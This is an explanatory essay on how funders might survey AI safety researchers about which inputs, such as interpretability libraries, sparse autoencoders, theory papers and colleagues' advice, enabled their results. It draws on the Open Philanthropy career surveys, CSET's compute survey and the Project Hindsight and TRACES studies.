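# Surveying researchers about which inputs enabled their AI safety work

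## What a survey of research inputs asks

A survey of research inputs is a questionnaire or interview in which researchers name the outside work they used to produce one of their results and judge how much it mattered. In AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from causing harm, this work includes software, datasets, trained models, papers, theories and advice. Funders are the most likely to want the answers. A foundation may have to choose between paying for another year of maintenance on a software library and paying the salary of someone who would use it, and it can't determine which is better from the library's own accounts.

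Much enabling work is valuable only through the results other people get with it. One example is sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split a language model's internal activity into parts that people can hope to interpret. Google DeepMind trained more than 400 of them on its open Gemma 2 models and released them for free. According to *Gemma Scope* (2024), it did so because the expense and difficulty of training them limited what interpretability researchers, who study how models work inside, could attempt. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of a larger follow-up, reports that the work involved about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters. It also credits the first release with enabling later studies of hallucination, of secrets held in a model, and of safer training. That may well be true, but Google DeepMind has a stake in people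 rating its release highly. The researchers who ran those later studies are better placed to know how much their work depended on the release.

Researchers also know about uses that never reached print. Howison and Bullard's 2016 study of 90 biology articles, which *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (2026) summarises, found that only 65% of the articles mentioned any software, and that between 31% and 43% of the 286 mentions were formal citations. *Best practices in software citation* (Van-Lane, Broekgaarden and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger studies put the formal share as low as 16–25%. It adds that even these rates probably overstate how much of the software researchers use gets cited, because they leave out software that nobody mentioned. *Evaluation of software impact designed for biomedical research* (2023) gives the example of a genome browser so basic that its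 users often don't think to cite it. These figures and examples come from other sciences, and AI safety papers may do better or worse. In every field, advice is presumably credited less often than software, since a useful conversation gets at most a line in the acknowledgements.

### Terms, and an invented example

An *input* is anything a project's result drew on that was made outside the project. The *focal result* is the one paper or finding a respondent answers questions about, and *credit* is how important the respondent says an input was to that result. Survey designers can ask about credit with an *unprompted question*, which respondents answer from memory, or a *prompted question*, which lists named inputs. They can also ask a *necessity question* (would the result have been possible without this input?) or a *share question*, in which respondents divide a fixed total, such as 100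 points, among inputs.

In a hypothetical example, three researchers want to know why a chat model agrees with users who are plainly wrong, a habit known as sycophancy. They find a handful of internal features that become active just before the model does this, and when they switch those features off, it does so less often. This result, the sycophancy finding, drew on five inputs.

- The open-weight model is a language model whose developer has published its parameters, so that anyone can run it and look inside.
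- The library lets researchers record and overwrite a model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading a text and producing one.
- The published sparse autoencoders turn each set of activations into a much longer list of numbers, mostly zeros, in which each non-zero entry ideally stands for one recognisable concept.
- The theory paper is about superposition, the hypothesis that a model fits more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions by storing them as overlapping directions.
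- The colleague's suggestion, made over lunch, was to compare how the model treats a false belief when the user holds it and when a stranger does.

The combination is ordinary. TransformerLens, a real library of this kind, supported 48 model architectures when Larson (2026) announced its latest major version in *TransformerLens 3.0*. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports a real study that uses Gemma Scope 2 and presents sparse autoencoders as a way to undo superposition.

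### Used, influential or necessary

Suppose a funder asks the first author what the sycophancy finding depended on. She could interpret "depended on" in three ways. An input was *used* if it went into the work, for example if the team ran the code, analyzed the data or followed the suggestion. It had *influence* if it changed a choice, such as which question to ask, which method to try or how to interpret an odd result. It was *necessary* if the team could not have got the result without it. The finding and the answers below are invented.

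| Input | Used? | Influenced choices? | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Yes | A little | Some open model was, this one wasn't |
| Library | Yes, every day | Hardly | No, but two more weeks of coding |
| Sparse autoencoders | Yes | Yes, they settled which model and layers to study | Probably, as the team could not afford to train its own |
| Theory paper | Not in any experiment | Yes, the team looked for directions and ignored single neurons | Probably not, the idea was widely known |
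| Colleague's suggestion | Yes | Yes, it became the main comparison | Hard to say |

How much a researcher uses an input can differ from how much it influences her work. The first author used the library for months, but it changed almost nothing about what she decided to do, while the theory paper shaped the whole search without being used in any experiment. If she lists what she used and the funder reads the list as what she needed, the library will look indispensable and the theory paper will be missing. Van-Lane and colleagues make a related distinction for software, between using a tool, mentioning it, building upon it and extending it, and suggest that tracking these separately may be more informative than counting total citations.

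Questions about necessity need the most care because they compare the actual project with one that never took place. The survey designer has to decide what that other project could do instead and how long it could take. For example, Mansfield (1991), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, surveyed research executives at 76 large American manufacturing firms about products and processes the firms had brought to market between 1975 and 1985. He asked what proportion could not have been developed "without substantial delay", meaning a year or more, in the absence of academic research from the previous fifteen years. He separately counted innovations that had received very substantial aid from such research but that the firm could have developed without it, given much more time and money. About 11% of new products fell into the first category and about 8% into the second.

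A question about whether a tool was necessary needs a time limit. Researchers could replace almost any tool given unlimited time, so without a limit they might answer with a "no" that is trivially true or a "yes" that is only loosely true. Mansfield's one-year limit probably suits manufacturing better than AI research, where a year's delay can mean studying a model that people have stopped using. A funder would have to pick a shorter limit and state it.

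Even with a limit, "necessary" is hard to separate from "very helpful". Mansfield observed that many of the aided innovations were technically possible without the academic work but would have made no economic sense, so in practice they could have gone into the "necessary" category. The same problem arises with the sparse autoencoders, because the team could have trained its own with enough money. Whether the published set was necessary depends on whether the funder means "possible" or "possible for these three people on their budget". The second reading is surely more useful. Mansfield also conceded that it is hard to rule out somebody else supplying the missing knowledge, although the firms he surveyed thought this extremely unlikely and estimated an average delay of at least nine years.

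An input can be necessary without being sufficient, so researchers' answers about which inputs were necessary can't be read as shares of the credit. In Mansfield's drug firms, about 27% of new products could not have appeared on time without recent academic research, while earlier work had put the universities' own share of drug discoveries at perhaps 10 or 15%. The figures differ because firms still had to extend and focus what the academics had found. Similarly, the open-weight model and the sparse autoencoders could each be completely necessary to the sycophancy finding. But if two equally good sets of autoencoders had been online, neither set would have been necessary, even though the team needed one of them.

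Necessity is the sense closest to what a funder wants to know when deciding how to spend money, because it concerns what would not have happened without the input. The first author can check what she used by opening her code, but she has the least evidence about whether it was necessary.

Usage counts, such as downloads, installs and repository stars, record that somebody fetched or bookmarked a piece of software, but not whether it led to a result. Citations record that authors named a work, but not whether they used it. *Evaluation of software impact designed for biomedical research* points out that authors sometimes cite work they haven't used. They also often fail to cite work they have used.

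### Four steps from question to answer

Even with one agreed sense of "depended on", a respondent may give a wrong answer. In a 1984 chapter of *Background Papers*, by Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues, the psychologist Roger Tourangeau divided answering a question into four steps: understanding it, retrieving the relevant facts from memory, making a judgement if the question calls for one, and reporting an answer. His example was the question of whether someone has seen a doctor in the past two weeks. A respondent can count the two weeks from the wrong day, remember two similar visits as one, misjudge whether a visit fell inside the period, or leave out an embarrassing visit. The sycophancy finding's first author can make a mistake at any of the same four steps when asked what the work depended on.

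Respondents first have to understand the question. A researcher asked "Which tools did your finding depend on?" may not think of a theory paper or a lunchtime remark as a tool. She may also be unsure how many layers of software to list. Larson explains that since version 3.0, TransformerLens has kept Hugging Face's model code and wrapped its own interface around it, so anyone who works with the new interface relies on both layers but may well name only TransformerLens. Earlier questions can also change how respondents interpret later ones. Tourangeau cites survey research in which answers to a general question about happiness shifted when it followed questions about specific topics such as marriage. One interpretation was that people took the general question to exclude what they had already covered. Similarly, an author who has just rated sparse autoencoders might leave them out when asked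 on the next page what mattered overall.

Retrieval fails in several ways, which affect some of the five inputs more than others. Some things never enter long-term memory because people do them without attention, and importing a library at the top of a file takes very little. The psychologist Marigold Linton, who tested her memory for the events of her own life over several years, found that she lost the ability to tell similar events apart, so a researcher may struggle to recall one useful lunch among fifty. When researchers remember some inputs better than others and the errors run in a consistent direction, the result is *recall bias*.

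People also remember things that didn't happen. In an experiment by Loftus and Palmer, people watched a film of a traffic accident and then estimated the cars' speed. Those who heard that the cars had "smashed into" each other were more than twice as likely as those who heard "hit" to report later, wrongly, that they had seen broken glass. Writing a paper could similarly distort a researcher's memory of her project. If her introduction presents the experiment as following step by step from superposition theory, she may come to remember the project that way, including the parts the team discovered by accident. Survey designers can check for such false memories by listing a *placebo item*, a plausible input that the project is known not to have used, and measuring how often respondents credit it.

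Even if she remembers all five inputs correctly, she still has to weigh them, and she may mistake *salience*, how readily an input comes to mind, for importance. People wrongly judge that more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter, presumably because words that begin with R are easier to recall. Tourangeau lists studies in which people attributed causal significance to whatever was salient during an event. She might likewise give the sparse autoencoders some credit just because they produced the paper's most striking figure.

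Whether an input was necessary is harder to judge. To say whether the finding was possible without the sparse autoencoders, the first author has to imagine what the team would have tried instead. *Gemma Scope* contrasts them with probing, an earlier technique that is much easier to apply, in which researchers train a simple classifier to detect a chosen property in a model's activations. With a probe, the team might have shown that the model represents the user's error before agreeing with it, without finding the separate features that drive the agreement. Two co-authors with identical memories of the project could honestly disagree about whether that would have been the same result.

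In the last step, reporting, people leave things out to avoid embarrassment, invent things to avoid disappointing the interviewer, and settle doubtful cases by guessing what the situation calls for. In Tourangeau's example, a respondent wonders whether a telephone call counts as seeing a doctor. Similarly, the first author wonders whether a remark over lunch counts as an input, and her answer may depend on whether she thinks the funder wants a complete list or a short one. She may also have a stake in the answer, since she loses nothing by rating the sparse autoencoders generously if the funder also paid for them and is considering her next application.

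Tourangeau said from the start that the four steps are a simplification, since a respondent may pick an answer before the interviewer has finished the question. Three decades later, in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, Tourangeau (2018) judged that the model was still producing useful research but had neglected motivational and social sources of error. He recommended supplementing it with two ideas. The first is satisficing, in which respondents settle for an acceptable answer to save the effort of finding the best one. A busy researcher, for example, might copy the tools from her last grant report. The second treats the survey as a conversation, in which respondents try to work out what the questioner wants to know.

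The model is good at separating errors that look identical in the data. If the colleague's suggestion gets no credit, the first author may have forgotten the lunch, or she may remember it but not think that remarks count. A reminder on the questionnaire would fix the first problem, while the second calls for a better definition of an input.

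## Surveys already run in the AI safety field

The most detailed survey of influences on people in AI safety covered their careers rather than their research results. Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, asked people which events in their lives had most increased the good they could expect to do. Its staff wanted to make better grants to groups, programmes and writers in and around effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many respondents worked or planned to work on risks from advanced AI, but others worked on biosecurity or on building the movement.

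Eli Rose and Claire Zabel, who ran the survey, invited only people whose careers they or their advisers thought unusually valuable. Of 242 invitees, 217 (about 90%) responded, a high rate for a questionnaire that took most people about three hours. Open Philanthropy, the funder, had estimated two hours and offered a $200 honorarium that respondents could keep or give to charity. It could see who gave each answer. Some of the advisers who suggested respondents worked at organisations that those respondents later rated.

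The funder's staff and advisers then gave each respondent a weight, their best guess at how much good the person's career would do. Two people with a weight of 50 counted as much as one person with a weight of 100. Most weights were below 100 and a few were much larger, so a handful of people could change a weighted result substantially. The staff stressed that the weights were guesses, some of which they would already change. The main results hardly changed when they left out roughly the bottom 30% of respondents, about whom they tended to know least. This provides little reassurance about the weighted results, because these people had counted for little in them.

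### Four measures of the same influence

Respondents first wrote a free-form list of whatever had increased their expected impact beyond what was normal for people of similar ability and background. They considered their teenage years, then their life since age 19, and then people who had affected them directly. The instructions were to list factors broadly and not to worry yet about what would have happened otherwise. Respondents then picked the four factors from this list that mattered most.

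*Top factors* is the share of all these picks that went to a given item. Respondents made 867 picks in their own words, so someone had to sort them. "Finding 80K online" and "80k Coaching" would both count towards 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. If a respondent named two authors in one pick, each got half. Only about 38% of the picks named a particular person, organisation, piece of writing or meeting place. The rest were things like a supportive family, medical school or "EA community", which left very few picks for any one item. The organisations ranked third, fourth and fifth on the unweighted count were each named by fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents, so a few different answers could have changed their order.

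*Mentions* is the share of respondents who brought up an item anywhere in these open answers, whether or not it made their top four. Rose read every response and tagged the items by hand. This measure uses much more data and picks up things that helped many people moderately, but it counts an item mentioned in passing the same as one that was a turning point.

Later in the questionnaire, respondents rated 34 named influences (organisations, works such as books and blogs, and places for discussion such as forums and local groups). The scale ran from "hindered my positive impact a lot" to "helped me a lot". *Impact points* scores "slightly helped" as 1, "helped" as 3 and "helped a lot" as 10, and the matching grades of hindrance as −1, −3 and −10. Respondents could use each of the two extreme answers at most three times, which kept enthusiastic respondents from giving every influence a 10.

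Respondents could also tick more than one answer for the same influence, in which case the staff averaged the values. For example, someone who said that a forum had both slightly hindered and helped them gave it (−1 + 3) / 2 = 1 point. To get an influence's weighted share, the staff multiplied each respondent's points for it by that respondent's weight, summed the products, and divided by the same sum for all influences together. No influence got more than 10% of the points, and the highest-scoring influence got about 40 times as many as the lowest-scoring one.

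In a question after the list, respondents named the three influences that had the biggest positive impact on them. *Top influences* is the share of those choices that each influence received. Respondents could write in influences that weren't on the list, but write-ins made up only 6% of the choices.

The measures can rank the same two influences differently even if everyone answers perfectly. Suppose that in a survey with equal weights, a workshop helped 5 people a lot and a blog helped 50 others slightly. Each gets 50 impact points. If everyone mentions what helped them, the blog gets 50 mentions and the workshop gets 5. The workshop probably ranks higher on top factors and top influences, since few people will use one of their picks on something that helped slightly. A funder who cares about total benefit could defend any of these results, depending on how much bigger "a lot" is than "slightly".

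### How far the answers disagree

Arithmetic of this kind can't explain all the disagreement in the real data. Open Philanthropy itself came 1st or 2nd on the two measures based on prompted questions, where people worked from a list, and 13th or 15th on the two based on unprompted questions, where they answered from memory. Local effective altruism groups, including student groups, came 4th or 7th on the prompted measures and 1st, or tied for 1st with 80,000 Hours, on the unprompted ones.

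The staff advised readers to mostly ignore the funder's own position, because they couldn't tell how much of the credit was for grants to other items on the list, and because respondents knew who would read their answers. But respondents knew that when answering the open questions too, so it can't fully explain the gap of more than ten places between the funder's position there and on the list. Seeing the funder's name on a list, next to a request to say how much it had helped, must have changed the answers, if only by reminding people where their money came from.

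Rose also looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about 20% contradicted themselves. They had named an organisation, work or discussion platform among the four most important factors in their lives, but when choosing from a list of 34, they preferred one that hadn't made their top four. They had three places to fill, so they could have added another influence without contradiction, but anything in their top four should have ranked above it. These respondents had just spent hours thinking about the subject, and presumably most of them were trying to be accurate.

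OpenAI did very well on weighted measures and substantially worse on unweighted ones, because its employees tended to get high weights and to rate their employer as good for their impact. The funder's guess about whose careers were valuable therefore partly determined which organisations looked influential. Some of the employees may have been right about OpenAI's effect on their impact. They answered before the group that founded Anthropic left the company.

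Other findings were more reliable. Before the survey, the staff thought it plausible that a few efforts did more than 100 times as much good as the rest. None of the four measures showed a difference that large, although a scale on which the strongest answer is worth only ten times the weakest tends to understate differences. The list of 34 was also a good one. Respondents named many other things in their open answers, but no unlisted influence from the movement's surroundings came up repeatedly. The nearest was the blog *Wait But Why*, which mattered to only a few respondents.

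The results for individual people matter most to a funder of research. When the staff compared only organisations, works and discussion platforms, organisations got 60–70% of the credit. On top factors, where respondents could also name someone they had talked to, organisations got about 40% and specific people about 30%. The list of 34 had no people on it, so a friend or supervisor could get impact points only if a respondent wrote the name in. Respondents also gave far less information about write-ins than about listed items. A prompted survey of research inputs that lists only software, datasets and papers would probably miss much of the advice researchers received, for the same reasons.

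Rose recommended putting about equal weight on each of the four measures, since all had flaws and it wasn't clear how to weigh one flaw against another. Two of the measures come from the open questions and two from the list, so unprompted and prompted answers count about equally. This is sensible when nobody knows which is closer to the truth, but it doesn't correct errors that all four measures share, such as any bias from every respondent writing to a funder.

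Another shared limit is that nearly all the data came from success stories. Rose pointed out in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the survey captured very little about people who had started towards this work and turned away, or who might have started under other conditions. An influence that helped 20 respondents but drove 20 other people out of the field would look excellent. Open Philanthropy also published only the ten highest scorers on each measure, because it didn't want to rank organisations publicly on evidence that outsiders could easily misread. As a result, other funders can't see from the public version which influences did badly.

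### The 2023 repeat

The same team ran a similar survey in 2023. Its 329 respondents included employees of AI companies, staff at technical and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. Asya works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which funds efforts to bring people into work on catastrophic risks. In 2026, Asya published some of the survey's results in a post urging more people to make such efforts their career.

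The published figures come from an unprompted question about the four most important influences on a respondent's career. The team sorted the answers into groups by hand and called the grouping somewhat subjective. These are the items that at least nine people named.

| Influence | What it is | Respondents (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| University group | Student groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | Careers advice organisation | 66 | 20% |
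| EAG and EAGx | Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | Essays on rationality and AI risk | 37 | 11% |
| "Broad group" | Presumably a community as a whole | 22 | 7% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | Philosophy of effective altruism | 17 | 5% |
| Lightcone | Organisation behind the forum LessWrong, which accounts for 12 of the 15 | 15 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | Moral philosophy | 14 | 4% |
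| Open Philanthropy | The funder that ran the survey | 14 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | Philosophy of existential risk and AI | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | Philosophy of existential risk | 12 | 4% |
| EA Forum | Online forum | 11 | 3% |
| Redwood | AI safety research organisation, with 7 of the 9 for its training courses | 9 | 3% |
| FHI | Future of Humanity Institute, formerly at Oxford | 9 | 3% |
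| Scott Alexander's writing | Blog | 9 | 3% |

Another ten items got five to seven mentions each. One of them, with six, was MATS, which trains AI safety researchers and is now one of the team's biggest grantees. That count is a poor measure of its value, because the programme was still young in 2023. In the 2020 survey, people typically took two to four years to get from first contact with the ideas to the kind of involvement that got them an invitation.

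Asya's main figure is that 60% of respondents put at least one programme or organisation funded by the team among their top four. This is good evidence that deliberate efforts reach the people they're meant to reach. But it doesn't mean that grantees get 60% of the credit, because a respondent counts in full even if only one of their four answers is a grantee and the other three are a partner, a book and curiosity. University groups were named 82 times, which the table gives as 25% of respondents. If everyone gave four answers, that is about 6% of the 1,316 total. The 2020 survey reported its top factors as percentages of answers, so its figures can't be compared with the 2023 ones to find a trend.

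The published table has no figures from prompted questions, so it doesn't show whether the funder's rank would again have jumped once people saw its name. Without a prompt, 14 people listed the funder, the same number as listed Peter Singer's writing.

Asya also asked eight people how they had come to do their current work and published short accounts of their answers. One of them, Max, met the organisers of a small retreat through somebody he knew at college. At the retreat he met a man who offered him a job as a teaching assistant on a machine learning course run by Redwood. He expected to be there for three days but stayed for six weeks. The teaching led to an internship, where he got to know the person who later hired him. Without any one of these steps he might well not have been hired, so each was arguably necessary, and a list of four influences forces him to choose among them. Research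 projects often develop this way too. For example, a conversation leads to a dataset, the team finds something odd in the data, and that leads them to a theory paper.

### What researchers use, want and lack

A few smaller studies looked more closely at researchers' daily work. In March 2022, a team that wanted to build language-model tools for alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, ran an open survey on how these researchers spend their time and which tools they use. It received 22 responses. As a group, the respondents spent most of their time reading, writing, brainstorming and talking with colleagues, though some mostly wrote code.

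The time respondents spent on an activity was a poor guide to how much they valued it. Most spent little of their week in conversation, yet several thought it was among the most valuable things they did. One estimated that discussion took up under 2% of working time but valued it above everything else. Another estimated that talking with knowledgeable people took up perhaps 5%, and found that ideas changed in unexpected ways during those conversations. A third spent about half the time programming experiments but guessed that the 15% spent on developing ideas had the most impact.

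When asked to imagine tools that didn't exist yet, many respondents strongly favoured an AI version of their favourite researcher that could comment on drafts, so they seem to have wanted more conversation. The survey had only 22 volunteers, so its results can't be estimates for the field, and the organisers used GPT-3, an early language model, to help summarise the open answers. Still, the results are a reason for funders not to treat hours of use as a stand-in for importance.

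A 2026 survey asked AI safety researchers only about open-source software they wished they had. On a five-minute form, open until 1 September, they could name code they kept rewriting, features an existing tool lacked, or experiments they couldn't run. The organiser, who had worked on the latest major version of TransformerLens, wanted to give newcomers to the field something useful to build.

A funder can act on such a wish list directly, which is a practical advantage over questions about the past. But the list will leave out libraries that already do their job, however much depends on them. Neel Nanda started TransformerLens because he was frustrated with the tools he had. A wish list drawn up before then might have included such a library, but one drawn up now would at most include requests for improvements to it. To decide whether to keep paying for its maintenance, a funder would have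 to ask a different question.

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, asked researchers about an input they often can't get, sufficient access to the most capable AI models. At the time, companies mostly let outsiders send text to these models and read the replies. Interpretability researchers need more access because they have to record and change what happens inside the model. Bucknall interviewed 12 researchers, nearly all for about half an hour. Six worked on alignment, four on evaluating models and two on interpretability. He asked them all the same standard questions, followed up freely, and sorted the notable quotes into themes.

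Seven interviewees, all with academic posts, said that access could decide whether a project happened. One recalled projects that the lab might have pursued but had dropped in favour of others. Another wanted to study how fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) changes a model's behaviour, but couldn't without permission to fine-tune. Eight researchers complained that they knew too little about the models they studied. Researchers outside the company who haven't seen a model's training data can't tell whether it learned a worrying behaviour from examples or arrived at it in some other way.

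One researcher's account comes close to answering a necessity question. The researcher's team had tried to use feedback written by a language model to improve other language models, but the first results, with a model called InstructGPT, were mediocre. A few weeks later OpenAI made the model behind ChatGPT available to developers, and the team resumed the project. The researcher said that the work needed models above a certain size and that even the largest models with public weights were too small, so OpenAI's service was basically the only choice. The researcher could be this definite because the team had tried the obvious substitute and found it inadequate. Few teams have such evidence about their inputs, because they rarely try to do without something that works.

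Bucknall and Trager also collected 66 AI safety papers from 2020 to early 2023 and recorded how the researchers had accessed the models they studied. Of the 37 papers from companies, 26 relied on internal access to models, compared with one of the 18 academic papers. Ten of the academic papers used open models. None of the 25 interpretability papers relied solely on a company's online service, which fits what the interviewees said about needing to see a model's internals.

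The papers in the study give a firm record of what people used, without relying on anyone's memory, but they can't reveal projects that never happened. Only the interviews can, and they rest on a dozen people's recollections, mostly without details that anyone could check. A survey built around focal results will have the same limitation as the papers, because respondents can say what a finding depended on but can't describe findings that don't exist because an input was missing. Both the interviews and the papers predate many of today's open models, so a new round might find that researchers lack other things.

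### Compute, data and talent

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) ran the survey that came closest to asking what a particular piece of research depended on, though it covered AI research in general. CSET ran it in 2022, when American policymakers were considering spending $2.25 billion on a national research resource, largely because they believed researchers were short of compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI systems. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports 410 complete and 123 partial responses from people in the United States who had published at leading AI venues or worked in the industry. The median respondent took eight minutes.

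CSET asked respondents to think of the project from the previous five years that had contributed most to progress in their field, and the one that had used the most compute. For 67%, these were the same project. Respondents then rated how important several factors had been to the success of the project that had contributed most. Ninety per cent rated "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" as very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data.

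These ratings are rightly about a single piece of work that the respondent knows well, but they are hard to use to assign credit to inputs. An input has to come from outside the project, and most of the talent in a project belongs to the people who carried it out, including the respondent. Few researchers would say that talent had little to do with their best work. Respondents also rated each factor separately, so they could call all of them extremely important.

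CSET did include questions that made people choose. Given twice the budget for their current or latest project, 52% would first hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute. Respondents also said they had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute. The answers agree across differently worded questions, which makes the result about talent more believable than the 90% alone would.

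But the ranking changed when Gelles and colleagues asked what had driven progress in AI as a whole over the past decade. Most respondents (59%) strongly agreed that it was more compute, the highest figure for any of five factors, and only 32% strongly agreed that it was more researchers. Both sets of answers can be right, because the skill of one team is different from the number of people in a field, and a field can advance through a few huge projects that most of its members never work on. A funder could still go badly wrong by using data from one question to answer the other, because the most important input to the average project may not be the most important input to the field.

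Respondents may also benefit from the answers they give. *The AI innovation race*, a law firm's commentary on the survey, reports that CSET warned of some self-interest and self-importance in researchers' views about what drives progress. CSET nevertheless concluded that talent is in some ways more important than compute for fostering AI research, and that governments should pair any spending on compute with support for people. Heavy users of compute worried more than other respondents about running short of it. An average over all respondents would hide their concern, though they may include the people behind some of the field's most influential results.

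The materials from CSET's compute survey are at least as useful as the findings for anyone designing a new survey. CSET tested early versions of the questionnaire in interviews with researchers, and *Compute Survey 2022* includes the final version and the analysis code. CSET withheld the raw answers because of the rules of its ethics review. It also received 47 further responses through personal networks, which it left out of the main analysis. The core results didn't change when it reran the analysis with them included.

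None of these surveys asked researchers how much specific inputs contributed to one of their results. Open Philanthropy's respondents credited named sources, but for influencing their careers. CSET's respondents judged a single project, but only by broad classes such as compute and data, so someone whose best work depended on one dataset couldn't say which. The wish list and the interviews about access dealt mainly with what researchers lacked. A funder who wants to compare a library with a theory paper can use methods from all of them, but will have to collect new answers.

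## Choosing the results, the respondents and the time span

Before writing any questions, survey designers choose whose work to ask about, whether to include work that failed, how old an input may be, and whether to trace what those inputs themselves depended on. These choices can determine which inputs look important.

### People, results or users

Designers can sample researchers and ask each about a piece of work, or sample results and ask the people who produced them. The answers differ when some results have many more authors than others. If a field has ten papers by teams of ten that each needed a large computing cluster, 100 single-author papers that each needed a free library, and nobody on two papers, then half of its 200 researchers would credit the cluster, but only 9% of the papers needed it. A funder who wants more results should care about the 9%. Designers who have already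 sampled people can recover this figure by dividing the weight of each answer by the number of authors on the paper.

If a survey samples people, someone also has to choose which result to ask each person about. CSET let its respondents pick the project that had contributed most to their field. This yields projects they know well but favours successes and presumably also projects that make a good story. Designers could instead ask about the last project a respondent finished, or draw one at random from the respondent's publications. Sampling results directly avoids the problem but requires a list to sample from, and a list of papers omits work that companies don't publish.

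Another approach starts with an input and surveys its known users. For example, Google DeepMind could write to everyone who has cited Gemma Scope. These people could explain in detail what they did with it and what they would have done otherwise. But if 90% of them called it important, that wouldn't show how often interpretability research depends on it, since the survey would have skipped everyone who managed without it. It also wouldn't allow a comparison with a rival tool whose users nobody contacted. Citations also identify only the users who published. Download records or a support forum would reach more people, including some whose projects produced no results and so couldn't appear in a sample of results.

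### The missing failures

Suppose researchers start 100 interpretability projects, and 40 produce a result. A survey of the teams behind those 40 finds that 20 used a published set of sparse autoencoders. The table gives three invented possibilities for the 60 abandoned projects.

| Abandoned projects that used the autoencoders | Success rate with them | Success rate without them |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 60 | 20 of 50 (40%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
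| 6 of 60 | 20 of 26 (77%) | 20 of 74 (27%) |
| 48 of 60 | 20 of 68 (29%) | 20 of 32 (63%) |

If half of the abandoned projects used the autoencoders, the autoencoders made no visible difference. If only six did, projects with autoencoders succeeded almost three times as often as projects without. If 48 did, the autoencoders may have led teams into work that failed. The survey of successes gives the same figure, 50%, in all three cases. Asking the successful teams whether the autoencoders were necessary doesn't help distinguish the cases, because a team that succeeded with a tool rarely knows how many others failed with it.

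A random sample of 20 of the 60 abandoned projects would usually be enough to tell the three cases apart, since it would contain about 10, 2 or 16 projects that used the autoencoders, depending on the case. The easiest way to get such a sample is probably to ask each respondent the same questions about the focal result and the last project they gave up. This would also pick up projects that stopped because an input was missing, like the ones Bucknall and Trager's interviewees described.

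The comparison still wouldn't prove that the tool caused anything. If ambitious teams use autoencoders on the hardest problems, the tool will look worse than it is. The survey will also miss people who left the field after a failed project.

The US Department of Defense faced this problem in the 1960s, when it wanted to know which research had been useful and how to manage research better. In Project Hindsight, teams of specialists traced the origins of 20 weapon systems and other major pieces of equipment, with help from hundreds of people who searched their files and memories. The project's director, Raymond Isenson, conceded in *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) that the teams had studied only successes and had no control group.

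Isenson's defence was that failure is very hard to define. The NAVAHO missile never entered service, but engineers developed guidance systems, airborne digital computers and liquid-fuel rocket engines for it. When the teams traced the history of later missiles, aircraft and nuclear submarines, they almost always arrived at NAVAHO or something older. Isenson suggested that perhaps only inconclusive research counts as a failure, and that this is hard to distinguish from unfinished research. He has a point, and an abandoned alignment project might likewise leave behind a dataset that somebody else needs. But this seems to be a reason to ask what came out of abandoned projects rather than to leave them out.

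Hindsight had an easy, partial substitute for records of failure. Isenson compared the shares of useful advances that came from universities, industry and military laboratories with their shares of applied research money. The shares matched to within a few percentage points, so he concluded that no kind of organisation was significantly more efficient than the others. Without the budget figures, the kind that received the most money might have looked the most productive for that reason alone. A funder of AI safety research could similarly compare the number of results for which researchers credit a tool with the number of projects that tried it, if download or access records give even a rough count of those projects.

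### How far back to look

Hindsight is better known for its finding on basic research, which depended heavily on the time span. The teams compared each system with an older one that met roughly the same requirements, and listed the science and technology that the older system hadn't used. They traced each item back to "events", each a new idea together with the work that first tested it. They spent about three months on each system, looked no further back than the end of the Second World War, and documented 710 events. Isenson classified 91% of these as research in technology, leaving 9% for science.

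Most of the events fell between 1945 and 1963, so the window was about 18 years long. Results from basic research on an assigned problem typically entered the design of a weapon after nine years. Undirected basic research, which aims only to extend knowledge, could take 20 years or more, so a lot of it could not have been counted.

Isenson acknowledged that none of the scientific events would have been possible without theories such as classical mechanics, thermodynamics and electromagnetism. Counting each use of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations or Ohm's law in these weapons, he wrote, would give a total far above 710. He warned that Hindsight could not support valid conclusions about the long-term value of undirected research.

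The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, commissioned a reply. *TRACES*, published by the Illinois Institute of Technology in 1968, followed five innovations back to their origins, some as far as the 1850s. The innovations were the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory) and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique for studying unstable molecules). The history of ferrites starts with crystal chemistry in 1895 and ends with their first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s. About 70% of the events in these histories were "non-mission" research, done without a practical goal, and this research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

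The TRACES data allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap between 9% and 70% comes from the time span. Twenty years before the innovation, about 70% of the non-mission events had already happened, compared with 38% of the events in research that had a practical goal. If TRACES had left out everything older than 20 years, the non-mission share would have fallen from 70% to somewhere between 41% and 53%, depending on how many of the remaining events were late-stage development. A shorter span alone could therefore remove a large part of the credit given to basic research, but it can't account for the whole gap.

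Much of the rest probably comes from what each study compared. Hindsight counted only what was new since the previous weapon, so a theory that engineers had used for both generations got no credit, however essential it was. TRACES looked at new kinds of products, so it had less earlier work to exclude. The studies' categories also don't match exactly, and both studies counted all events equally. The transistor, one of Hindsight's few advances from basic science, affected many systems, which a count of events can't show.

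One defence of Hindsight is that its events became rarer towards the start of its window, whereas they might have become more common if there had been many contributions just before it. But nearly all of the events were technological, and a decline in those is compatible with an earlier peak in basic science, which is what TRACES found. Isenson and his colleague Chalmers Sherwin suggested in 1967 that the method could be extended backwards in steps. They thought a single long step would be much harder, because a military radio from 1966 had almost nothing in common with one from 1916.

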